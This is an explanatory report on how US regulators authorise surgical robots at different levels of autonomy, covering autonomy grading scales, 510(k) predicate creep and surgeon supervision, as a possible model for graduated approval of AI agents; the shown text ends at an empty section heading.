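# Graduated autonomy approval in surgical robotics as a model for AI deployment

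## Surgical robots, AI agents and the approval of devices

Graduated autonomy approval is the idea that a regulator should let a machine act with less human involvement one step at a time, and should allow each step only on evidence that it is safe. Surgery is an obvious place to look for a working example, because surgeons have operated with robots since the early 1990s. The machines now range from instruments that a surgeon moves continuously to tools that cut bone along a computed path while the surgeon watches. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise these machines before they can be sold. By December 2026 it had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). If regulators have found a sound way to give surgical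 robots more autonomy, the same method might work for AI agents, which are software that carries out long tasks with little human help.

### Controlling a robot and supervising one

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is teleoperated. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified three-dimensional view from inside the patient's body and moves a set of hand controls. Arms at the bedside repeat those movements in real time, using small jointed instruments that enter through one or a few small incisions. Intuitive tells patients in *About da Vinci Systems* that "robots don't perform surgery". The FDA likewise writes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that a device of this kind is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. Medtronic's Hugo, which works on the same principle, had its first commercial cases in the United States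 at the start of 2026 (MedTech Dive, 2026).

Think Surgical's TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot called Robodoc until 2014, divides the work differently. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure for a knee replacement. Before the operation, the surgeon places virtual implants on a three-dimensional model of the patient's knee, which a workstation builds from a CT scan. This planning takes 15 to 20 minutes and determines where the robot will cut. In the operating room, the team pins the thigh bone and shin bone to a frame on the robot so that the leg cannot move relative to it. The surgeon then records the positions of landmarks on the bones, which the software uses to align the plan with the leg. Once the surgeon switches the robot on, it mills all the bone surfaces, and the surgeon can stop it with an override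 button.

While watching the robot, the surgeon has to move soft tissue out of the cutter's way or stop the machine, because the robot follows its planned path and cannot tell one kind of tissue from another. The Singapore team abandoned the robot in 10% of its patients, and Liow and colleagues cite reports of abandonment rates as high as 22%. Their robot did not let the surgeon change the plan during the operation. A newer robot, the subject of *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, does allow this, but the surgeon still supervises the milling to protect soft tissue.

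Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, use the da Vinci and the TSolution One to show the range of current practice, and they grade these two kinds of robot differently on an autonomy scale. They also argue that patient-specific planning and automated cutting undermine the official presumption that surgical robots have no autonomy. FDA's product category for orthopaedic robots tends to support this argument. Its definition, republished by the consultancy Innolitics in *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, covers machines that execute surgical movements "under user supervision", which is looser than direct control.

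### Three classes and three routes

Even so, the two machines are in the same legal class. Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by how much regulation is needed to give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective.

Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have the least potential for harm. They are subject to general controls, the basic rules on registration, manufacture and labelling that apply to every device. According to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, about 74% of Class I devices need no notification before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk. General controls are not enough for them, but FDA knows enough about each type to write extra requirements, known as special controls. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, which sustain life, are implanted, or might pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

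According to Lee and colleagues, FDA regulates all surgical robots as Class II devices. The class is broad and also includes the clinical mercury thermometer. Within it, FDA classifies the da Vinci under endoscopes and their accessories, and the TSolution One under stereotaxic instruments, a category whose legal definition describes a rigid frame for guiding probes into the brain and nervous system.

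A new device falls into Class III by default, and most makers want it in a lower class. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Under FDA's guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technological characteristics must also be the same, or differ without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they differ, the maker has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA relies partly on its earlier decisions about the predicate, and it asks for more evidence as the differences grow.

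A recent case shows how small the step can be. In a letter of 31 July, FDA (2026) cleared a software change to the da Vinci 5 that lets the surgeon use a menu to retract selected instruments so that an assistant can remove them. The predicate was an earlier version of the same robot. Intuitive supplied software tests and tests of how people use the feature, and FDA cleared the change two months after receiving the submission.

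If no suitable predicate exists, a maker can ask FDA for De Novo classification. This route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, for which general controls, plus special controls where necessary, would be enough. If FDA agrees, it creates a classification for the device, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, came to market this way in 2017.

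Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. Comparison with a predicate does not count. A PMA requires clinical evidence, whereas only some 510(k) and De Novo submissions do.

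FDA device review has no separate category for autonomy. In a 510(k) review, a robot's greater autonomy counts as a difference in technology. That difference blocks clearance only if it changes the intended use, raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, or leaves the maker unable to show equivalent performance. FDA noted in 2014 that it rarely denied clearance because new technology raised different questions.

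### Intended use and indications for use

The intended use of a device is its general purpose. Its indications for use are narrower and specify the disease or condition the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, and the patients it is for. FDA's stock example is a scalpel. Its intended use is to cut tissue, but a particular scalpel might be indicated for making incisions in the cornea. The da Vinci 5 is intended to assist in the accurate control of endoscopic instruments in minimally invasive surgery. Its indications fill a long paragraph with instruments and types of operation, and they limit the system to adults.

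A manufacturer can often add an indication without changing a device's intended use. The FDA cleared a version of the TSolution One for hip replacement (FDA, 2017) and in 2019 cleared a knee version with the hip system as predicate (Innolitics, *TSolution One Total Knee Application*). The agency accepted that the knee was a new indication but that the intended use was the same, since in both joints the robot carries out a surgeon's plan "under the direction of the surgeon". Think Surgical still ran a clinical study of 115 patients. None had any of the seven complications that the study used as its main measure of safety, and 13% ended up with a poorly aligned leg, against 32% in past records of manual surgery. The study had no randomised comparison group, so the alignment comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

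FDA sometimes treats a new indication as a new intended use. Its example is a device cleared for destroying heart tissue that the maker now wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. FDA requires a PMA because, although the technology is similar, the treatment needs a long and complex pattern of scars, with a greater danger of damaging the heart's own signalling, and only a study of patient outcomes can show whether it works. The agency also lists changes that deserve particular attention when judging whether an intended use is new, including a new part of the body, a new group of patients and a move from hospital to home. The list does not include a reduction in human control, but that change might still require a new 510(k) under the general rule for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA applies this rule alongside the one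 on major changes of intended use.

### Permissions outside FDA

Before a maker may sell a device above the lowest risk level in the European Union, the device's compliance with the law is checked by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Each hospital decides whether to buy a robot, which surgeons may use it and what training they must complete first.

The hospital's role matters because FDA controls what a maker may claim for a robot but generally does not regulate the practice of medicine, including how a surgeon uses the robot. For example, FDA has authorised no robotically assisted device specifically for preventing or treating cancer, but it is aware that surgeons continue to use them for both.

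### General AI agents

A general AI agent is software, built on a general-purpose AI model, that can do many kinds of task and uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It might use tools such as a web browser, a program for running code or access to somebody's files. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give an example in which a user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent draws up a plan, surveys the literature, reads a few works closely, uses them to frame research questions and looks for data to answer those questions. It collects its findings in a document as it goes. If it needs a password that only the user has, it stops and asks for it.

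A developer could have used the same model and tools to build this agent to do much less unprompted. The user might do the planning and reading while the agent only suggests search terms, or the agent might have to wait for approval before every action. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", is a design decision separate from capability.

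Capability and permission are harder to separate in the bone-milling robot. The surgeon supervises partly because the machine cannot tell tissues apart, so the limit on its permission makes up for a gap in its capability. A developer may restrict an agent for the same reason, but may also restrict one that performs very well, because a mistake would have serious consequences or because somebody has to answer for the result. The robot and the agent also differ in scope. The TSolution One prepares bone for hip and knee implants, which FDA can specify as an indication, whereas an agent that has just finished an economic report could next repair a computer program or shop online.

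### The idea under examination

The proposal to license machines by degrees of autonomy comes down to a chain of five steps:

1. Grade how much of a task the machine plans and carries out without a person.
2. Require evidence before each increase in that grade.
3. Fix in advance which changes the maker may carry out without asking again.
4. Watch the results once the machine is in use.
5. Withdraw permission if the results are bad.

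A regulator using graduated approval might at first allow a milling robot to cut only while a surgeon watches with a stop button within reach. If a trial then showed that a new sensor kept the cutter away from ligaments, the regulator might let the surgeon do other work during the milling. The maker could improve the sensor's software within limits agreed beforehand, and hospitals would report injuries. After a series of injuries, the regulator would require the surgeon to watch again.

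No regulator runs this whole chain for surgical robots as one scheme, though different groups handle parts of it. Researchers have defined grades of autonomy, but FDA does not license devices by them. The evidence FDA requires before sale depends on a device's risk and its similarity to a predicate. FDA can authorise a list of future changes together with a device, under a predetermined change control plan. Makers and hospitals send it reports of malfunctions and injuries. It can also take a device off the market, but a hospital that has lost confidence in a robot, or in a surgeon's use of one, can act sooner. Lee and colleagues want regulators to adopt a framework that recognises levels of autonomy, which suggests that they found none in force.

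The FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and included the topic among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Industry and patient groups have already asked for changes to the draft, including narrower cybersecurity requirements, and for answers to questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). On 2 December the agency opened a two-day workshop on weighing the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*). FDA guidance is not legally binding, however. It can recommend what evidence the maker of a more autonomous robot should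 submit, but it could not by itself create a licence graded by level of autonomy.

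## How the autonomy of a surgical robot is graded

To approve autonomy in steps, a regulator would need to define the steps so that makers, surgeons and its own reviewers all apply them in the same way. Most people in the field start from a scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics*, an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. They pointed out that carmakers had agreed levels of automation and that medical robotics had none. Their scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, with a few sentences on each. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, later worked out in more detail what a robot must be able to do at each level. Lee and colleagues then adapted the scale to classify the robots the FDA had already cleared.

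### What the surgeon hands over at each level

Stitching is a convenient example, because researchers have described how a robot might help with it at several levels.

At Level 0 (no autonomy), the robot follows the surgeon's movements, and the surgeon makes every stitch through the controls. Yang and colleagues also assign Level 0 to robots that scale these movements down, because the robot still makes the motion the surgeon wanted.

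At Level 1 (robot assistance), the surgeon still moves the instrument continuously, but the robot influences how it moves. For example, the robot may use a "virtual fixture", which pushes back when the instrument nears a forbidden region. It may also compensate for the patient's movements. Attanasio and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of compensation reduced missed targets in a suturing task by a third.

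At Level 2 (task autonomy), the surgeon lets the robot carry out a task. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary. The surgeon's control is now discrete, meaning that the surgeon switches the robot on and off but no longer steers it. The robot cannot set any part of the plan. Attanasio and colleagues note that this is the first level at which the machine has full control of the instruments.

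At Level 3 (conditional autonomy), the robot also plans the task. It uses live images to work out where each stitch should start and how long it should be, and the surgeon approves the plan or chooses between several. Attanasio and colleagues also require the robot to keep monitoring the tissue and update the plan as it works, a demanding condition that is not in the original definition.

At Level 4 (high autonomy), the robot makes medical decisions and links tasks into a whole operation under a surgeon's supervision. Yang and colleagues compare it to a trainee who operates while a senior surgeon looks on. The closest thing to Level 4 that Attanasio and colleagues found was a laboratory experiment on artificial tissue, in which a robot felt for a hidden tumour, cut it out and sealed the wound with glue. It removed the tumour successfully in half of the attempts.

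At Level 5 (full autonomy), the surgeon gives up supervision as well. Yang and colleagues considered such a robot science fiction, and Attanasio and colleagues left the level out of their review because they had no examples.

Lee and colleagues call their version Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics, or LASR. They reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot, so teleoperated robots move up to Level 1 and all robots are graded from 1 to 5. They also distinguish the upper levels more precisely. A Level 3 robot proposes plans, and the surgeon selects or revises one. A Level 4 robot picks the best plan itself and needs only the surgeon's approval, but it must then be able to finish the operation without intervention. A Level 5 robot does not need approval. Each robot gets the level of its most autonomous feature, however small a part of the operation that feature covers.

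### Grading four functions separately

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, took another approach in the same year. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report with the number IEC/TR 60601-4-1, is guidance to help manufacturers manage the risks of equipment that has some "degree of autonomy". As Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, quote it, the formal definition of that term is a taxonomy based on the equipment's properties and capabilities "related to autonomy", which is close to circular. The useful part is a division of the work into four functions:

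1. Generating the options for what to do.
2. Selecting one of them.
3. Executing it.
4. Monitoring the result.

A person, a machine or both may perform each function. IEC describes three methods (descriptive, binary and weighted) for turning this division of work into a grade. It also tells manufacturers of more autonomous equipment to consider whether the operator will stay aware of the situation, react in time and notice a malfunction.

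Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, use the four functions to describe a proposed assistant for endoscopic surgery. The AI would suggest how several instruments should move together, keep track of the tissue and carry out small movements that the surgeon could override at any moment. The surgeon would choose the task, and the AI could choose only between minor movements, within limits approved beforehand. Wang and colleagues also give the system a level, "2-3", which is much less informative than this description. Their description also shows that "selecting" can mean choosing the next stage of an operation or choosing the angle of a pair of forceps, so anyone who applies the method has to specify how large a choice they mean.

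The table below applies the four functions to four commercial robots. The allocation is an interpretation of published descriptions, not an official classification by IEC or the makers.

| Robot | Generating options | Selecting | Executing | Monitoring | LASR level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot's arms | Surgeon | 1 |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon, on an ultrasound image | Surgeon | Robot | Mainly the surgeon | 2 |
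| TSolution One | Surgeon, with planning software | Surgeon | Robot | Mainly the surgeon | 3 |
| ARTAS | Mainly the robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot and surgeon | 3 |

The da Vinci is easy to grade. It is at Level 0 on Attanasio and colleagues' scale and Level 1 on LASR, but only because the two scales start at different numbers.

With the AquaBeam, the surgeon identifies the outline of the prostate on an ultrasound scan, and a water jet then removes the tissue by itself. This fits Level 2 well, and Attanasio and colleagues call it a "remarkable example" of a Level 2 system in clinical use. But they also include it in a picture of commercial platforms that they describe as having no autonomy.

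The TSolution One is harder to grade. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3 because its software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy and the robot then prepares the bone automatically. But in the study by Liow and colleagues, the surgeons drew up the plan themselves and the robot only followed it. A Level 3 robot is supposed to monitor the surgical environment and update its strategy, and on those two functions the TSolution One looks more like a Level 2 robot with good planning software.

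The ARTAS, which removes hair follicles for transplanting, has a better claim to Level 3. According to its maker, Venus Concept, the system tracks the characteristics of each follicle, maps past and future grafts, lines up the tool at the best angle and adjusts when the patient moves. The evidence for this is weak, because Lee and colleagues took the description from the company's marketing and found no mention of the machine-learning features in the FDA summary documents. A licence based on autonomy levels would need a better source than the maker's website.

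### How many robots are at each level

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's records up to December 2023. They screened 37,981 entries by hand, grouped entries for the same machine, and identified 49 different robots. They placed 42 (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3, and none at Level 4 or 5.

Besides the AquaBeam, the Level 2 group contains the Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery with automated camera control; the CorPath GRX, which a heart specialist steers by joystick with some automated movements; and the TMINI, a handheld bone-cutting tool that corrects for the surgeon's hand movements. The third Level 3 robot, the Mona Lisa, proposes where to sample the prostate and positions the needle guide.

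These figures give little support to the idea that surgical robots are moving up the scale one level at a time. The ARTAS and the Mona Lisa were first cleared in 2011 and the TSolution One in 2015, and Lee and colleagues found no new Level 3 robot in the next eight years. Three of the four Level 2 robots, however, date from 2017 or later.

The totals also depend on methodological choices. Grading each robot by its most autonomous feature puts the CorPath at Level 2, although Attanasio and colleagues discuss its automatic guidewire rotation under Level 1. The definition of a surgical robot excludes machines that treat patients with radiation or focused ultrasound, because they need no incision. Some of those machines carry out a planned treatment with little human involvement. One researcher did the screening, and the review gives no figure for how often independent graders would agree on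 a level.

FDA's total has since passed 50, but review articles still relied on these percentages in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January of that year, repeats the 86% and the 6%. It says the Level 3 robots can perform tasks such as suturing, which none of the three does. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, from July, gives no count and reports only that several commercial systems operate at the lower levels and that no system has reached the highest.

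### Where graders disagree

Published grades for robots that mill bone range from Level 0 to Level 4. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, put Robodoc, the TSolution One's predecessor, at Level 2 because a human selects the task and the robot performs it under supervision. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, describe bone milling by active orthopaedic robots as a Level 4 action. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (January 2024) puts Robodoc at Level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992 and at Level 2 for knee replacements in 2000, and the TSolution One at Level 3.

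Dental robots do something similar in the jaw. The most independent ones reach the site by themselves and prepare the bone for an implant along a planned path, while the clinician supervises. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, from July 2026, places them at Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

These authors mostly agree about what the machines do but differ over which functions should decide the grade. Gumbs and colleagues look mainly at whether a machine or a person carries out the step that changes the tissue, so they also put laser eye surgery at Level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They also say that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at Level 5 "in all but name", since these devices sense, decide and act for years without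 a clinician.

Gumbs and colleagues concede that this autonomy may be "programmed rather than learned". That would matter a great deal to Attanasio and colleagues, who distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine behaves predictably and can make only small adjustments, so it fails if conditions change too much, whereas an autonomous machine copes with large changes by replanning. An eye laser running a fixed sequence is automatic by that test. It would probably be graded Level 2 on LASR, the level for preprogrammed actions, and a pacemaker would not count as a surgical robot.

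The stricter reading seems closer to the original scale, in which a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions. An eye laser carries out decisions that the surgeon has already made. But Gumbs and colleagues are right that surgeons have for years let machines cut tissue without a hand on the controls, and a low level on the scale can obscure this.

Some of the variation is harder to defend. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* places the da Vinci at Level 0 for its approval in 2000 and at Level 2 for operations at the base of the tongue in 2005. The surgeon controls the instruments directly in both cases, so the higher level does not seem to reflect any task the robot had taken over.

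A spread this large would be a serious problem for a licensing scheme. If Level 4 required a large clinical trial and Level 2 did not, the maker of a bone mill would have a strong incentive to argue for Level 2, and could cite published work in support. Grading the four functions separately would not remove all the disagreement, since people could still dispute how much of a plan comes from the software, but they would at least be disputing that question directly. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, from July 2026, similarly argues for reporting what the robot can do, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without human input and who remains accountable, because a single label hides the differences.

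### Autonomy is not a measure of risk

Even if graders agreed on a robot's level, the level would be a poor guide to how dangerous the robot is. If the ARTAS, at Level 3, misjudges the angle of a follicle, the patient probably loses a graft, but a surgeon who slips while using a Level 1 robot on the heart may kill the patient. Lee and colleagues accept this limit of their scale and write that "risk is ultimately procedure-specific". Yang and colleagues made much the same point in 2017, when they warned that Level 3 could have very different implications for a robot that helps somebody at home and one that performs surgery.

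How closely a person must supervise a surgical robot depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the stakes. Ficuciello and colleagues compare Robodoc, which mills bone, with STAR, an experimental robot that has sewn together the intestine of an anaesthetised pig. They put both at Level 2 for those tasks. Bone is rigid, so engineers can measure it precisely and predict where it will be, but the intestine deforms and moves with breathing and blood flow. STAR's supervisor therefore has to pay closer attention than Robodoc's, and must also judge whether the robot is responding properly to changes that nobody predicted.

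Autonomy affects risk, and may raise or lower it. Yang and colleagues expect the danger from malfunctions to grow as humans oversee less and robots perceive and decide more. This is plausible within a single procedure, because a surgeon who is not holding the instrument has less chance to catch an error. But a robot may also prevent errors that humans make. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which surgeons used the same kind of computer plan but prepared the thigh bone either by hand or with Robodoc. No thigh bone fractured during surgery in the robot group, and the implants fitted better on X-ray. The comparison was small, but the more autonomous method may well have been safer in that operation.

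Nagy and Haidegger try to fix the scale by adding two more, each from 1 to 5. One grades the surroundings, from training models up to living tissue that moves and changes shape. The other grades the task, from moving pegs in a training exercise up to stopping acute bleeding. Rigid bone scores 3 for surroundings, while the intestine of a living animal would score 5, so the method separates the two robots that share Level 2. But both new scales measure difficulty, and an easy task can still do great harm if it goes wrong.

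*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, a proposal from June 2026, comes closer to measuring harm. Assessors grade perception, planning, execution and workflow management separately, and must also consider whether a failure could be reversed and what it might do to the patient. When the answers point to different levels, however, the overall grade follows the most autonomous action that the system may execute, so a regulator who saw only that grade would miss most of the information about harm.

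### What the levels are still good for

Defenders of the levels can reply that the levels were never mainly meant to measure risk. They describe how the surgeon and the robot divide the job, and someone has to know that to decide what the surgeon must do while the robot works. Lee and colleagues argue that the profession will need rules of practice for each level whatever regulators decide.

Ficuciello and colleagues show what such rules might contain. At Level 1, the surgeon must be able to override the robot's corrections and have enough time and information to know when to do so. At Level 2, the surgeon must watch the robot with hands off and interrupt it promptly. At Level 3, the surgeon must also judge the robot's plan by understanding the reasons for it and comparing it with the alternatives in the time available. Approving a plan that the surgeon cannot assess would not count as meaningful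 control. These duties would shape training, and a surgeon who had carried them out could argue after an injury that someone else was at fault.

This is a good argument for describing how surgeon and robot share the work, but a weaker one for relying on a single number. Ficuciello and colleagues themselves conclude that robots at the same level can need different kinds of supervision. The surgeon's duties also depend on how disputed cases are graded. With a bone mill, the surgeon has to watch the cutting if the robot belongs at Level 2, and also has to check a plan the machine produced if it belongs at Level 3. To find out which duties apply in a particular hospital, one would have to ask who drew up the plan, and the answer would make the level unnecessary.

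## How regulators authorise surgical robots of different autonomy

Monogram's knee-replacement robot, the mBôs, shows how FDA treats autonomy when it compares a robot with a predicate. Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant manufacturer that has since bought Monogram, calls the robot "semi-autonomous". FDA cleared it in March 2025, and four months later Monogram began a clinical study of a more autonomous version.

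### How FDA cleared a knee robot

The *510k Decision Making Flowchart*, the Digital Medicine Society's copy of an FDA chart, shows the steps for determining substantial equivalence. Reviewers first check the predicate, then the intended use, then the technology. If the technology differs but doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, they review the manufacturer's test methods and results. Under FDA's 2014 guidance, a device that passes goes into the same class as its predicate.

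The maker of a new robot proposes the predicate, the existing device it will be compared with. Monogram proposed Stryker's Mako knee robot and compared the two machines in a summary that Innolitics has republished. Both are for total knee replacement, so their intended use was the same, and most of their technology matched.

| | Mako (predicate) | mBôs (new device) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Surgeon places virtual implants on a model from a CT scan | Same |
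| Robot arm | Holds the saw in line with the planned cut | Same |
| Moving the saw forward | Surgeon guides the handpiece | Surgeon presses a foot pedal |
| Starting the blade | Mechanical trigger | Force-based trigger, used with the pedal |
| Limits on the saw | Virtual boundaries around each cut | Straight paths within the boundaries of the bone |

Monogram described the two machines as having "slight differences" in how they establish the plane of a cut, and its summary does not include the word "autonomous". The surgeon no longer pushes the saw towards the bone by hand, but this counted as an ordinary technical difference in the review.

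To show that the differences did no harm, Monogram measured how accurately the robot cut cadaver knees, how precisely the arm and saw reached their positions, and how well the software matched the plan to the real bone. It also checked the blade's path and the effect on soft tissue. Surgeons and operating-room staff then performed simulated operations on synthetic and cadaver knees. FDA cleared the robot after 238 days. The summary lists these tests but gives no numerical results and mentions no operation on a living patient.

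### When FDA wants evidence from patients

Monogram's lack of clinical data is normal. US law requires FDA to choose the least burdensome way of settling whether two devices are equivalent, and laboratory tests are often enough. FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft, describes four situations in which a maker may need clinical data:

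- The new device has different indications for use.
- It has different technological characteristics.
- Laboratory and animal tests cannot settle whether it is equivalent.
- A new or increased risk has come to light with the predicate.

The mBôs was in the second situation, but FDA evidently accepted cadaver tests as sufficient evidence. Under the draft, clinical data can include patient registries, medical records and published studies of a comparable device, so they need not come from a new trial. They do not include human factors tests, which examine whether people can use a device safely.

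Lee and colleagues recorded the authorisation route and the evidence for each of the 49 robots in their review. All were in Class II, following a precedent FDA set in 1993 when it cleared a robot called AESOP. FDA authorised 44 (90%) through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Nineteen (39%) had clinical data: 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1, three of the four at Level 2 and all three at Level 3.

This could mean that FDA asks for more evidence as autonomy rises. But only seven robots were above Level 1, and the counts do not show why each maker ran a study or how good it was. The choice of route shows no such pattern, as six of those seven robots came through 510(k) and four of the five De Novo robots were at Level 1. A robot may go through De Novo because it lacks a predicate, even if it is no more autonomous than other robots.

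However, a De Novo decision can set evidence requirements for later robots. The special controls for MIRA, a surgical robot that FDA authorised through De Novo, include human factors testing and a label with a detailed summary of clinical results, according to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*. A maker may need to go through De Novo only once. FDA authorised CMR Surgical's Versius robot through De Novo in October 2024 and later cleared its successor through 510(k), MedTech Dive reported.

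In December 2025, FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a robot that the surgeon steers throughout, for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes breast tissue but keeps the nipple. In a *Citizen Petition* for a patient-safety group, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026) asked FDA to withdraw that indication. They objected that FDA had relied on laboratory and cadaver tests and short-term trial results while the main trial was still running, before anyone knew how often the cancer would return or how long patients would live.

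The petition is an advocacy document, and the da Vinci SP did have results from a randomised trial. Although the mBôs does more of the work itself, it apparently had no patient data. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but in these the operation and the disease seem to have influenced the evidence more than the robot's autonomy did.

### The surgeon as the main safeguard

According to Lee and colleagues, the Level 2 and Level 3 robots on the market control risk by requiring the surgeon to review the plan and choose which automated actions the robot carries out. In effect, FDA clears the robot and surgeon together. If the mBôs software suggests a poor implant position, the surgeon should notice before cutting starts. If the saw gets too close to a ligament, the surgeon can pull it back by hand.

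This safeguard works only if the surgeon notices the error, understands it and acts in time. In August 2026, an official in FDA's device centre warned in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) that autonomy can interfere with this in several ways. People who interact less with a device may lose track of what it is doing and how the patient is. They may also trust the device over their own judgement when the device is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. The device may also carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.

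These problems should get worse as a robot moves up the scale. A surgeon who steers the instrument is almost certain to notice its movement, but one who supervises a Level 2 robot has to keep watching a machine that is usually right. A Level 4 robot might alert the surgeon only when its uncertainty passes a set limit. The surgeon would then have to take over at the most difficult moment, after a long period of doing very little. If the robot made an error while its uncertainty was below the limit, it would not alert the surgeon. A Level 5 robot would have to be safe without a surgeon's supervision.

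Agler also expects autonomous systems to reduce fatigue and perform tasks more consistently, and a surgeon who does not have to steer might watch more carefully. Whether autonomy makes surgeons more or less attentive overall probably depends on the robot and has to be tested. One good test would be to plant errors in the surgical plan and measure how often surgeons catch them in time. Monogram reported that every participant in its simulated operations used the robot successfully, which is encouraging but does not measure how well surgeons catch errors.

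### How small steps add up

Because each cleared robot can become the predicate for the next, a series of small changes can lead to a machine very different from the first. Critics call this predicate creep. Lee and colleagues cite a case study of it in a surgical robot. The knee robots show how such a chain might develop. The first two steps below are real and the rest are hypothetical.

1. The robot holds the saw in line with the cut, and the surgeon guides it forward by hand (the Mako).
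2. The surgeon moves the saw forward with a foot pedal (the mBôs).
3. The surgeon holds the pedal down, and the robot chooses the speed and completes the cut.
4. The surgeon presses the pedal once, and the robot makes all the cuts in order while the surgeon watches.
5. The robot also changes the plan during the operation if the ligaments are looser than expected, and continues unless the surgeon objects.

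At each step, the maker could show that the new robot cuts cadaver bone as accurately as the one before. Nobody would have to compare the fifth robot with the first, even though the first cannot cut unless the surgeon moves the saw and the fifth can carry out a plan no surgeon has approved.

Small losses of safety could also build up unnoticed. Suppose the tests at each step cannot detect a 10% rise in the rate of some complication. After four such rises, the rate would be about 46% higher than the original (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), even though every robot had passed its comparison. Each robot could just as well be slightly safer than the last, but the comparisons would not reveal that either.

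FDA could break the chain by deciding that a robot which changes its own plan raises different questions of safety from one that follows the surgeon's. Congress seems to have wanted this kind of judgement. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* quotes a 1976 House committee report that recommended reading "substantially equivalent" narrowly where safety required it. It is hard to predict whether FDA would stop the chain at step 5, because it has rarely refused clearance on this ground. FDA would probably not stop it at step 4, since the TSolution One already mills bone while the surgeon watches.

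Shapiro argues in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that comparison with a predicate is the right approach for most medical devices. This is surely true for a new scalpel or a slightly better camera. Small steps also have an advantage if enough time passes between versions for surgeons to discover each one's faults through use.

### Clearing the supervised version first

In October 2025, Zimmer Biomet expected to bring Monogram's mBôs to market with its own implants by early 2027. Zimmer Biomet (2026) reported in February that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous version" was still in clinical trials, and the company plans to launch it in late 2027 or early 2028, according to ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Adds to String of Enabling Technology Deals*.

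The company obtained clearance for a supervised robot first and is collecting evidence from patients for the more autonomous one. This looks a lot like graduated approval, but no FDA rule required that order. The supervised version will also have had at most about a year of ordinary use before its successor arrives, which is long enough to find out whether the saw injures ligaments but too short to learn how long the implants last.

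It is also unclear how autonomous the new robot will be. On the LASR scale, a fully autonomous robot needs no surgeon's approval, so "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" is close to a contradiction. In November 2026 the company presented a broader concept, "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", promising to "transfer the burden, never the judgment". Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next operation* (2026) describes this as a design goal, not yet a single working system.

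In the same article, Jonathan Vigdorchik, a surgeon and Zimmer Biomet's chief science officer, explained that the feel of the soft tissue during knee surgery can require changes even to a careful plan. This is a practical reason for keeping the surgeon's judgement, because a robot that cut exactly as planned could still do the wrong thing. To be safe with less supervision, the robot would have to recognise when the knee differed from the plan.

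### Should the most autonomous robots need premarket approval?

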